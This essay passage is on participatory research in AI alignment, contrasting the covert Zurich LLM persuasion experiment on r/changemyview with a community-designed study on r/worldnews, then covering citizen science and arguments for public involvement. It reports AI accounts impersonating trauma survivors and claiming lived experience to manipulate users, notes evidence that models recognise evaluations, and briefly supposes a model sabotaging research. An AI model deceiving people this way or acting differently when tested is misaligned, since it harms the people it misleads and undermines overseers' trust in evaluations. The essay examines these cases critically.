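# Participatory research methods in AI alignment: the public as contributors rather than subjects

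## What is the difference between a research subject and a contributor?

In participatory research, the people affected by a question help decide what to ask, how to investigate it or what the results mean. Trade unionists, patients and community organisers have practised versions of it for decades. It is still uncommon in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and checking whether they do.

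Alignment research often involves members of the public. Companies pay people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, then train the model towards the preferred answers. Developers log and study users' conversations with their products, and social scientists survey people about what they want from AI. In nearly all of this work, someone else writes the questions, chooses the people and decides what happens to the answers.

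A research subject, as used here, is a person whom researchers study, or whose data they use, without giving that person a say in the research. A contributor knowingly gives data, labour or judgment to a study and has some say in it. Many journals prefer the word "participant", which covers both and so obscures the difference. Two experiments on Reddit, a website of topic forums run by volunteer moderators, illustrate this difference. In both, researchers changed what members of a forum read and did not ask each member for consent.

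### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

People on r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users, post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich replied to these posts from accounts run by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) without telling the users or moderators. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the extended abstract they released anonymously, gives a scientific reason for experimenting on a real forum. Earlier studies of AI persuasion relied on paid crowdworkers who knew researchers were watching them, so it was unclear whether the results would hold in ordinary life.

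The team's software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, ran a knockout tournament between them with an LLM as judge, and posted the winner after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling model's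 instructions, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that remained on the forum. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, against 3% for human commenters. These figures should be read with caution because more than half of the posts were excluded and the work was never published in a journal. The confidence intervals for personalised replies (13 to 25%) and generic ones (12 to 23%) also overlap almost entirely, so the profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the design, brought no measurable gain.

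The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study damaged the forum as well as individuals, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots have less reason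 to argue.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier. It considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Such advice does not bind researchers in Zurich. When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the insights important. It later promised stricter review and said that its committee would coordinate with online communities before any such experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised again and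 said they would not publish.

Part of the material survived because the moderators, with Reddit's permission, released an archive of the AI-generated comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments in *How Far Did They Go?*. The model claimed an identity of its own in 43% of them, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience, which it could not have had. The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder reported 1,783 comments in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

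The team could have asked the moderators beforehand without changing the result, though telling each poster that a reply came from an AI would certainly have changed it. A reader who commented under Retraction Watch's first report, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the team could have asked the forum about this type of deception in general terms, without saying when or where it would happen. The reader expected the forum to say no, which is probably right, but that is a poor excuse for not asking. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly supply data and help to researchers who approach them first. The moderators also contrasted the study with one by OpenAI, which had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The people who wrote those discussions were research subjects too, since they had no say in how OpenAI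 used their words, but nobody had interfered in their conversations.

### The joint experiment on r/worldnews

Both good and bad experiments can interfere with people. In late 2016 J. Nathan Matias, working under the ethics committee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to influence readers of r/worldnews, a news forum with more than 14 million subscribers. The committee waived individual consent, so Matias obtained the community's consent, as he explains in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023).

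The study began with a worry that if moderators encouraged people to fact-check a dubious story, the story could rise in Reddit's rankings. Reddit's ranking algorithm responds to what users do, so it might treat the extra comments as a sign of popularity. Matias developed this hypothesis with dozens of community leaders over several months of video calls and written exchanges. The leaders had no access to Reddit's current code, but they had watched the rankings for years and suspected that comments affected them. The moderators drew up the list of news sites to include, most of them British tabloids that readers often reported for inaccuracy. They also gave Matias's software, CivilServant, the access it needed to post messages in the forum.

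Whenever someone submitted an article from a listed site, the software randomly assigned the discussion to one of three groups. In the first, it pinned a message above the discussion encouraging readers to look for further evidence and link to it. In the second, the message also suggested voting down low-quality articles. In the control group, it pinned no message. The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. Every four minutes, CivilServant recorded votes and, for part of the period, each article's position among the top 300.

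Both messages made readers more likely to post links to evidence. Matias estimates that the request to fact-check could produce 27 more comments with links per day, in discussions that received 494 comments a day in total. The effect on the algorithm is less certain. His preregistered test found no clear change in an article's highest rank. He attributed this to interference, because all the articles compete in one ranking and a change in one article's position affects the others. He then ran a separate regression for each four-minute step in an article's first seven hours, adjusting for the number of other articles carrying a message. In these regressions, the fact-checking message lowered an article by as many as 25 places, enough to take it off the front page, while the message that also mentioned voting had no discernible effect on rank. Because he added this analysis after the planned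 one found no clear effect, it is weaker evidence, and the 25-place fall is best treated as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

The result also contradicted the community's prediction. If there was an effect, the moderators, their colleagues and Matias were all wrong about its direction. The community's knowledge of the forum gave the study a question worth testing and a sensible list of sites, but a test was still needed to check the prediction.

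As in the Zurich experiment, nobody asked the readers of r/worldnews individually for consent, and a researcher tried to change their behaviour. But the message was in plain view, it contained no invented person, and the forum's moderators had shaped the study and could have refused it. Matias later joined Gilbert and Zimmer in a public statement on the Zurich experiment, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. They judged the experiment unethical, though the title makes plain that they did not want such research to stop.

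### Two origins

The idea that people should help run research that concerns them is much older than the internet. One source is the "action research" that the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed in the 1940s, in which researchers try to change a social situation, study what happens and adjust their next attempt. In the 1970s the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda and others developed a more political form, participatory action research, in which poor communities investigated their own circumstances with academics and used the findings for their own ends. Its practitioners expect community members to help frame the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it.

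The other tradition comes from Scandinavian workplaces. In Norway in the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that its members could study the computer systems employers were introducing and bargain over them. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark, and in the 1980s Nordic graphic workers helped design tools for newspaper production. This work became participatory design. It focused on designing technology rather than producing knowledge, and it aimed to give employees more power in dealing with employers, who already had plenty. Research on AI behaviour draws on both traditions, because a finding about how a system behaves may lead to a decision about how to build the next one.

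### Scales of participation

The best-known attempt to define how much say is enough is the ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published in 1969 after working on federal programmes for poor city districts. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" residents and call it participation. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Residents hold real power over decisions only on the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The users of r/changemyview fall outside the ladder, because nobody even claimed to consult them.

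In citizen science, volunteers do part of the scientific work. In 2009, Rick Bonney of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and colleagues described three types of project, which differ in the stages of the study that volunteers take part in. In a contributory project, scientists design the study and volunteers mainly supply data, such as bird counts. In a collaborative project, scientists provide the overall design, but volunteers may also help refine it, analyse the data or spread the results. In a co-created project, scientists and volunteers design the study together, and at least some volunteers take part in most or all of the steps. For the community leaders, the r/worldnews experiment falls somewhere between collaborative and co-created, because they helped with the hypothesis and the design but Matias did the analysis.

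*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation and derives four modes from them. In consultation, organisers ask people for their preferences, for example by having them rank options. In inclusion, people deliberate about options that are already fixed. In collaboration, they help create the options. In ownership, they shape the process and decide its outcome. The framework classifies a project separately by why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form the involvement takes, so one project can be in different modes at once. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

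### Which modes occur in practice

They then applied the framework to 80 papers describing participatory work on AI systems, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of those papers. Most of the work was consultation.

| What the 80 projects did | Number |
|---|---|
| Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had project leaders identify and choose the stakeholders | 74 |
| Elicited preferences or values, e.g. by survey, interview or role-play | 68 |
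| Engaged the same people more than once | 18 |
| Involved stakeholders in the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took stakeholders' input on the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community stakeholders throughout the project | 3 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

As the reviewers point out, the zero in the last row is partly a selection effect, because a project in which people had rejected AI was unlikely to become a paper about AI design. They also searched mainly computing conferences and could have missed work elsewhere. The review is from 2023 and covers the design of many kinds of AI system, from social robots to welfare tools, so its proportions may not hold for alignment research today. Still, all these papers came from people who were trying to be participatory, and projects without that aim probably don't give the public more power.

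The interviews suggest why ambitions shrink. Researchers in companies had to fit participation to targets set by management. Academics had to publish quickly and find the next grant, but building a relationship with a community takes years. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought that two hours were better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, at least when a token exercise replaces a more serious one, a practice critics call participation-washing.

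Many teams in the study were short of time and replaced the affected people with proxies. Some asked teachers to speak for children, or employees to speak for their own demographic group. Others had people train a model on their preferences and then let the model "vote" for them. One interviewee, who worked on a system for allocating resources, found that people's priorities changed while they were answering the questions. A person might start by wanting resources close to home and, after several comparisons, begin to think about poverty elsewhere. A model trained on preferences from a single session won't reflect later changes like this. Companies that train chatbots on paid ratings use a similar stand-in, and the raters seldom get to revise it.

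### A matter of degree

These scales measure two different things, which are easy to run together. One is the stage of research at which people come in, and the other is how much they can decide when they do. A paid rater may put hundreds of hours into a project and decide nothing except which of two answers is better. A moderator may spend one evening on a proposal and stop it. The Reddit cases differ on both counts:

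| | Posters on r/changemyview | Readers of r/worldnews | Moderators and other leaders of r/worldnews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No part | No part | Helped to form the hypothesis |
| Design | No part | No part | Chose the news sites |
| Data | Gave posts, personal histories and deltas unknowingly | Gave comments and votes below a visible message | Gave the software access to the forum |
| Analysis | No part | No part | Left to Matias |
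| Power to refuse | None | Could ignore the message | Could refuse the whole study |

By the definition at the start, the posters on r/changemyview were subjects and the leaders of r/worldnews were contributors. Ordinary readers of r/worldnews were closer to subjects, although others had agreed on their behalf. A paid rater falls in between because she knows she is giving her judgment but usually has no other say in the research. Someone who hands over chat records and can later withdraw them has slightly more control than the rater, even if a researcher wrote every question.

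A single study can therefore have both contributors and subjects, so readers may want to ask which people a claim of participation refers to. On r/worldnews, a few dozen people helped shape an experiment in a forum of 14 million.

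## Why involve the public in studying AI systems?

People who want the public to help study AI give four main reasons. Some expect better science, and some want evidence that only users can supply. Others think that the people who live with AI should help decide how it ought to behave, or that those harmed by a system are entitled to some power over it. These reasons lead to different studies, because a researcher who only wants better data can stop involving people once the data are good enough. Many researchers don't state their reason. *Towards socially robust policy modelling*, a review of projects in which computer modellers involved the public, distinguishes five rationales, including a right to a voice and value for money. None of the reviewed papers used these terms, so the reviewers had to infer each rationale from the stated goals.

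### Better science

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, set out the scientific case. J. Nathan Matias ran the r/worldnews experiment, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit whose statisticians study human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price recalls that both of them kept meeting scientists who considered participation ethical but feared that it would degrade their research. The argument against that fear has three premises:

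1. The results of an AI system depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on its software.
2. People who live or work with the system know things about those surroundings that developers and outside evaluators don't.
3. Evaluators can use that knowledge to ask better questions, choose better measures and draw sounder conclusions.

If all three hold, involving these people can make an evaluation more accurate.

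The setting in which an AI system is used can greatly change its effects. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child maltreatment see a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite an independent analysis in which the tool alone produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in for investigation. The staff's judgment reduced it to 9%, so a test of the software without the staff would have greatly overstated the county's actual disparity. Studies in logistics, farming and medicine cited in *Co-Producing AI* (2025) also suggest that frontline users can uncover risks that developers miss.

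It is harder to show that evaluators can turn such knowledge into better science. Matias and Price think this happens in five parts of an evaluation: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

In medicine, equipoise means genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Matias and Price use the word more broadly, to describe people who disagree or are unsure what to do but commit to a shared way of finding out and to accepting the answer. Their examples in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* are truth commissions and the bodies that decide who receives donated organs. An AI company and its critics could do the same by agreeing on a test, and on what would count as failing it, before anyone runs it.

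A measurement is misleading when it doesn't track what it is meant to represent. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system improves patients' health may measure healthcare costs, because they are easy to record. But costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, as HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* points out. A patient or a nurse would probably notice that lower costs don't always mean better health.

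The main example of the public helping to explain AI systems is r/worldnews, where the moderators' suspicion about Reddit's rankings turned out to be a good hypothesis but not a correct explanation.

Inference, the step from data to conclusion, can go wrong when a measure hides important errors. The original evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) relied on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen family in which the predicted harm occurs gets a higher score than a randomly chosen family in which it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool gives four families scores out of 20. Of two white families, the one whose child comes to harm scores 10 and the other scores 4. Of two Black families, the one whose child comes to harm scores 18 and the other scores 12. The tool ranks the families correctly within each race. Across all four pairs of a harmed and an unharmed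 child, it ranks three correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The AUC doesn't reveal that the one mistake places a Black family whose child is safe above a white family whose child is in danger.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and found that its ranking was biased against Black families, which the original evaluation had missed. HRDAG presents this as a lesson in the value of public involvement. But the two organisations did the statistics, and HRDAG's summary does not make clear what the families contributed.

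Interpretation means working out what a finding implies for the people it concerns. A project in Chicago provides an example of interpretation and a better-documented example of measurement.

### The Chicago police complaints

When someone complains about a Chicago police officer, the person who takes the complaint files it under one primary category. If a woman reports that an officer sexually assaulted her during a search, the department may file it as an illegal search, and anyone who later counts sexual assault complaints will miss hers. The Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface* describes this problem and the project that set out to correct it. The institute, a nonprofit journalism organisation on the city's South Side, had published data on police complaints for years, but some of the categories meant very little. Its director of data, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, told Khwaja (2021) in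 *Vol. 3 Issue 11* of the institute's newsletter that one was "conduct unbecoming - miscellaneous" and another was "miscellaneous - conduct unbecoming".

The lawsuit Green v. Chicago Police Department made the text of the complaints public. There were about 27,000 from 2011 to 2015, too many for a small newsroom to read, so Reynolds-Tyler planned to train a model to estimate how likely each complaint was to concern a given topic. Reporters could then start from what she called "a haystack full of needles".

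The model needed examples to learn from. More than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months to read complaints and labelled more than 4,000 of them, according to the Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*. HRDAG trained community organisers and other local people for the task. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021) explains that their labels included "sexual violation", "home invasion", "neglect" and "disabled". Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) reports that Reynolds-Tyler believed people from the affected community would understand the records in a way that an outsourced labeller could not. She and Tarak Shah of HRDAG then trained the model, named Judy, on the volunteers' labels and used it to sort the remaining complaints.

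The police department had often given a routine label such as "inappropriate search" to incidents that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police did nothing after people reported someone missing, a problem the project had not set out to find. Judy picked out 54 allegations of misconduct related to missing persons.

Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway, a reporter at City Bureau, started from those 54 records to investigate how the police treat cases of missing Black women and girls. They substantiated nearly all the types of allegation in the records, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Missing in Chicago*. The police had classed 99.8% of missing-person cases from 2000 to 2021 as "not criminal in nature". Newsday reports that the two journalists identified 11 probable homicides that the police had closed as non-criminal.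 Their series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

Before publishing the first findings on neglect, Reynolds-Tyler discussed them at a series of events in October 2021. Some events were only for Black women and non-binary people, and some were only for Black men. She wanted survivors' advice on how to talk about the findings and put them in context. She told Khwaja that people in her line of work become somewhat desensitised, so she was grateful to hear from others.

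The missing-persons work is the best evidence here for Matias and Price's argument, because the volunteers changed the question. The relabelling is less conclusive because any careful reader can see that a complaint describes a rape. Paid labellers with the same instructions might have done as well, and the published accounts of the project don't compare them with the volunteers. The volunteers were also using AI to study the police, rather than studying an AI system. The lesson still applies indirectly to AI evaluation, since somebody always has to decide what a test will count as harm.

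### Subjectivity, generality and cost

Scientists who hesitate to involve the public often worry about bias. People who have suffered from a system may see harm where there is none, or want a study to come out a certain way. Developers who grade their own products can also be biased, as can a police department that categorises complaints against its own officers. Good methods can limit the effects of bias in either case. On r/worldnews, random assignment allowed the data to contradict what the moderators and Matias believed. This protection is weaker when the same people define a harm and judge whether it occurred, so a project like the one in Chicago should have several people label each complaint independently and report how often they agree.

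A small group's findings may also not generalise. A few hundred volunteers in Chicago aren't representative of other cities, let alone of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Their findings can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The 54 allegations gave reporters good reason to investigate, but they don't establish how often Chicago's police neglect missing-person reports. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a representative sample, which volunteers rarely provide.

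Involving the public also takes time. In Chicago, five months of meetings with 200 people produced about 20 labelled complaints per volunteer. A language model could now label all 27,000 complaints in an afternoon, but someone would still have to decide which labels matter and check the model's work. Public involvement is probably most useful for those two tasks. Some of the difficulty of involving the public is also avoidable. *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* examines how members of the public took part in AI-Multiply, a health research project. Many of their difficulties came from poor preparation, facilitation and follow-up rather than from the complexity of the research.

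These replies make the scientific argument plausible, but they don't show how large the benefit is. Matias and Price describe their paper as a perspective, and it combines a literature review with case studies, several from their own work. Price writes that they began by hoping to show that participation doesn't weaken AI science, so it is unsurprising that their cases are mostly successes. Price concludes that "the data are clear", but that verdict needs evidence from a controlled comparison. Such a study would give the same AI system to several teams of evaluators, add lay contributors to half of them at random, and count the real flaws each team found for the same money.

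### Access to real conversations

A more practical reason to involve the public is that they can give researchers data on how AI systems behave in ordinary life. Companies hold nearly all the records of how people use chatbots, and outside researchers can seldom see them, but users can often obtain their own records and share them. Staged tests are a poor replacement for these records because a model may behave differently in a test and some problems only develop over months of use.

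The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, illustrates the problem with the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. The public knows about the conversations only because his family looked for them and then went to court. The group advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral about what caused his death. But its point about evidence does not depend on the cause, because a test lasting one session could not have shown a change that took months.

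Some researchers get data through partnerships with AI companies. The group objects that these arrangements are temporary, require inside contacts and may discourage researchers from publishing unflattering results. In a passage in Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025), Matias and Price report that scholars of consumer protection and environmental governance have described transparency as a "coevolutionary race", in which some parties advance science, some prevent it and some try to get round each new barrier. If the same holds for AI, researchers who rely on a single source of data should expect to lose it eventually, and contributions from users give them another.

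There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where 0.5 would be guessing. Today's models are probably better at this. Their ability to recognise tests weakens the assumption that a good score predicts good behaviour elsewhere, although it doesn't prove that they behave differently when tested.

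Instead of asking the public, researchers can simulate conversations by having one model play the user and another respond. They can generate as many as they like without intruding on anyone's privacy, including conversations that would be dangerous for a real person. If the simulated users were realistic, much of the argument from access would no longer hold.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistic simulated users are, so the Center for Humane Technology goes too far in calling their realism a "big, untested assumption". The study found that models trained as assistants make poor simulated users and, surprisingly, that better assistants make worse ones. The researchers then trained a model specifically to write like a user. When this more lifelike user asked for help with mathematics and programming, the success rate of the assistant GPT-4o fell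 from 74.6% to 57.4%. Tests with an unrealistically clear and cooperative user can therefore overstate how well an assistant performs. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may be different for current ones, and tasks with correct answers reveal little about how well a simulation captures a lonely person who returns every night. To find out, researchers would need to obtain real conversations and compare them with simulated ones.

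Better simulations may eventually overcome this objection, but *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* raises a more lasting one. It argues that even more accurate chatbots would be "categorically incapable" of replacing people with lived experience as patient advisers on health research. The argument is convincing when the patient's role is to hold researchers to account, because a simulated patient has nothing at stake, but less so when researchers only want to predict what a patient would type.

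Researchers' need for access to records of AI use is a weak argument for participation. It gives people a reason to share their records, but doesn't explain why they should help choose the research questions. The shared records may also come mostly from unusual users. If companies opened their logs to independent researchers under strict privacy rules, that would meet the need for access while leaving every user a research subject.

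### Legitimacy

One reason to involve the public is legitimacy. Judgments about whether an AI system behaves well rest partly on values. For example, measurement alone can't settle whether a chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses with a worried parent is careful or useless. Expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone better values than other people, and in a free society people should have a say in the rules that govern them. So people who live with AI systems should help decide what counts as good behaviour, even if their involvement doesn't make tests more accurate.

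The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* develops this idea for generative AI, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey. An "experimental public" is a temporary group that forms around an organised evaluation of a system. On this account, such groups matter most when the stakes are high, the system is uncertain and facts are hard to separate from values.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind at the time, raise the main difficulty. People at a company's workshop lack the rights that citizens have in a democracy, and the company doesn't have to answer to them, because it invited them and can ignore them. They conclude that participatory exercises run by private bodies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", least of all where the state will use force to carry out the decision.

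Birhane and colleagues note that participatory exercises usually exclude the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. Some advocates propose choosing participants at random to solve this. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the resulting panels as "lossy representations" of the public. In computing, a lossy copy is a compressed one that has lost some of the original.

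This objection limits the case for public involvement but doesn't refute it. Parliaments should decide whether the police may use facial recognition, but they won't decide how a chatbot should respond to a tasteless joke or how cautious it should be with medical questions. At present, mostly company staff make those choices. Involving the public is an improvement as long as nobody mistakes it for public consent, since a company that asks people for rules but makes the final decision itself has only received advice.

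### Justice and its critics

Some advocates go further and argue that people put at risk by AI systems should share control over them, because it is unjust to impose risks on people for someone else's benefit and give them no say. AI systems harm some groups more than others, and often the groups harmed the most have the least influence over the systems. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the founder of Measure, an organisation for community-led evaluation, writes that affected communities are often the first to notice a problem and the last to be believed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, on AI in healthcare, describes shared control as giving community members real authority over the criteria of an evaluation, the definition of success and the decision to deploy.

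The most serious criticism comes from people who share this aim but think institutions practise participation in ways that defeat it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of participation-washing, where people take part but can't change the outcome, and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" divides participation into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work includes people who don't know they are participating. Photographers took the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition, and crowdworkers labelled them. Drivers who use Google Maps supply data for its traffic predictions, and people label photographs when they solve online puzzles to prove they are human. These contributions improve someone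 else's product, often without the contributors' consent or any pay. Consultation is more visible but usually brief, and it can be done for show when an authority makes it a condition of a permit. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can offer such partnerships, because of how they make money. A software product earns most when it spreads to new places at little extra cost. A partnership with a community belongs to one place and needs constant upkeep, so every new market would require another. They do say what they would accept:

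- For work, companies should ask for consent, allow people to opt out and compensate those who take part.
- For consultation, organisers should design each exercise for its own setting and give marginalised people room to shape the system.
- For justice, partners should share knowledge openly over a long period, with a budget for it.

They also want a searchable database of projects where participation failed. The database would help correct a literature in which researchers mostly describe their own successes.

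Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful, but they worry about co-optation, in which a powerful organisation takes over a participatory effort for its own ends. They trace this to the 1920s, when the British Empire used the authority of local chiefs to enforce colonial rule in Africa and presented this as participation. Their modern example is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who built translation systems for African languages. Anyone could join, and members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, but a company with more computing power could take the open results, build a profitable product and leave the speakers with little.

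In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the data with companies and insisted that any technology built from it benefit Māori first. Birhane and colleagues count this kind of refusal as participation. They judge a project by how far participants can shape or veto it (empowerment), whether participants get a fair return (reciprocity) and whether the process leads organisers to question their own assumptions (reflexivity). They also consider how long the project lasts. They add that much of the benefit is slow and intangible, so a simple cost-benefit calculation may make good participation look wasteful.

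The two groups of critics disagree about what counts as participation. Sloane and colleagues count a driver as a participant if her phone sends data to a traffic model, because they want companies to recognise her work. Birhane and colleagues hold that people cannot participate without knowing it. The second view is more useful in research, because under the first the deceived posters on r/changemyview would count as participants too.

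Pandey and Saxena checked the worry that public participation can be just for show against 22 official documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Allegheny County reported that it had made community engagement a priority and held six project meetings. Its documents list staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among those consulted, but no families whose data is used by the AFST, the county's child welfare screening tool. In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Three years later, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it, but the council renewed the contract. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, with exceptions for emergencies,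 which the police themselves define.

Pandey and Saxena use the term "legibility trap" for a pattern in which agencies record what they can count, such as meetings and comments, but have no category for the demand that a system should not exist. Oakland partly avoided this because its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a citizens' commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents from them. Pandey and Saxena studied three places, which they chose to illustrate different versions of the problem. Official documents can show what an agency wrote down, but they are weaker evidence of the reasons for its decisions.

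The Detroit case also shows that the argument from justice is incomplete. Councillor James Tate defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena see this as reducing Petty's criticism to one preference among others. But victims of crime bear harm too, and many of them in Detroit are Black. The principle that those who bear the harm should share the power doesn't settle disagreements among them, so even a fair partnership needs a further rule for making decisions.

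### Which questions can lay people help answer?

All four arguments are strongest for harms that people encounter when using a system. A user can recognise that a chatbot has become manipulative over several weeks, that it misunderstands her dialect or that its advice is useless to someone without a car. The arguments also apply well to questions of values, where people need no technical knowledge to have a relevant opinion, and to failures that depend on a workplace or an institution, such as when overworked staff stop questioning a risk score.

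The case for public involvement is weaker for failures that ordinary users never see. If a model sabotaged its developer's research, only the developer's staff could notice. Some dangerous abilities appear only in specialised tests that no responsible organisation would open to everyone.

It is also unclear how far lay people can help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Making Science Public (2025) expresses the hope that communities will shape "the values deep within the mathematical heart of AI systems". That could mean choosing the values, which lay people can do, or finding out how a model's billions of numbers encode them, which takes years of training. Health research suggests a division of labour. In *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, residents of a London borough who were new to research spent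 six workshops making art and discussing AI. They drew up a list of priorities that informed the algorithms, which the researchers built. Lay contributors could similarly tell interpretability researchers which behaviours most need explaining, and the researchers could look for the explanations.

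## What have citizen science and patient-led research shown?

Astronomers and doctors have worked with lay contributors for much longer than AI researchers have, and some of them have carefully counted the mistakes. In large citizen-science projects such as Galaxy Zoo, Foldit and eBird, professional scientists set the questions and volunteers do much of the work. In AIDS drug trials, a study of lithium as a treatment for the fatal nerve disease ALS, and a survey of long COVID, patients changed the research itself.

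### Galaxy Zoo

Most large galaxies are either spirals or smooth ellipticals, and astronomers sort them by shape to study how they formed. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed almost 900,000 galaxies, but the largest set that professionals had sorted by eye contained about 50,000. Many researchers used colour as a substitute for shape, which misclassifies red spirals and blue ellipticals. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2008) put the images online and asked the public to sort them.

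Anyone could join after reading a short tutorial and correctly classifying more than 11 of 15 test galaxies. The website then showed one galaxy at a time, with buttons for an elliptical, three kinds of spiral (clockwise, anticlockwise and unclear), a merger, and "star or don't know". About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, an average of 38 per galaxy. The team counted only a person's first vote on each galaxy and discarded the votes of 36 users who had repeatedly classified the same galaxies. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of its votes agreed.

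The clean catalogue matched professional ones more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. In one, the volunteers and the physicist Michael Longo agreed on the direction of the spiral arms in 99.6% of cases. Lintott and his colleagues re-examined the ten disagreements and concluded that Longo was wrong in all ten. The volunteers were more likely than astronomers to misclassify galaxies with faint discs as elliptical, probably because the instructions never mentioned discs. The 80% rule also left about two thirds of the galaxies unclassified.

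Volunteers sometimes went beyond the task. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked on the project's forum about a blue smudge near one galaxy. Astronomers found it was an enormous cloud of glowing gas, of a kind they had not known to look for.

### When is a majority more reliable than its members?

Suppose each volunteer classifies a galaxy correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If five people vote, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

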